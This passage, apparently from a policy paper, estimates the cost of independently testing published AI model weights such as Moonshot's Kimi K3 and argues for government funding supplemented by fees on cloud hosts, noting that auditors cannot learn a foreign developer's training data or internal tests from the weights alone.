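Testing the published weights is affordable. Five specialists working for a month would cost about $146,000 at IFP's rate of $350,000 per post per year, and a week's chip rental for a model the size of Kimi K3 would add $10,750. The total is about $157,000 per model, or $1.6 million a year for ten models. A month of full fine-tuning would add roughly $915,000 each time.

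Cloud companies that sell access to the model could pay part of this cost. They profit from the model, are subject to US law, and all run the same weights, so one test would cover them all. If ten hosts shared the basic cost, each would pay about $15,700. A government could make the fee a condition of selling access to models above a certain level of ability. But people who run their own copies would pay nothing, and hosts might drop a model with few customers before anyone had tested it.

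The government should therefore pay for the basic test, which also protects people who never use the model, and charge hosts for more detailed work on business risks. The public report shouldn't depend on those fees. CAISI already has an agreement to support AI evaluation in federal purchasing, so agencies could use the same results when deciding what to buy.

Funding alone can't get an auditor all the information it would want from a foreign developer. An auditor can't tell from the weights what Moonshot removed from its training data, which internal tests it ran or what it plans to release next. To learn these things, the auditor needs Moonshot's consent, help from the Chinese government, or a law that makes cooperation a condition of doing business in a market Moonshot wants to keep.
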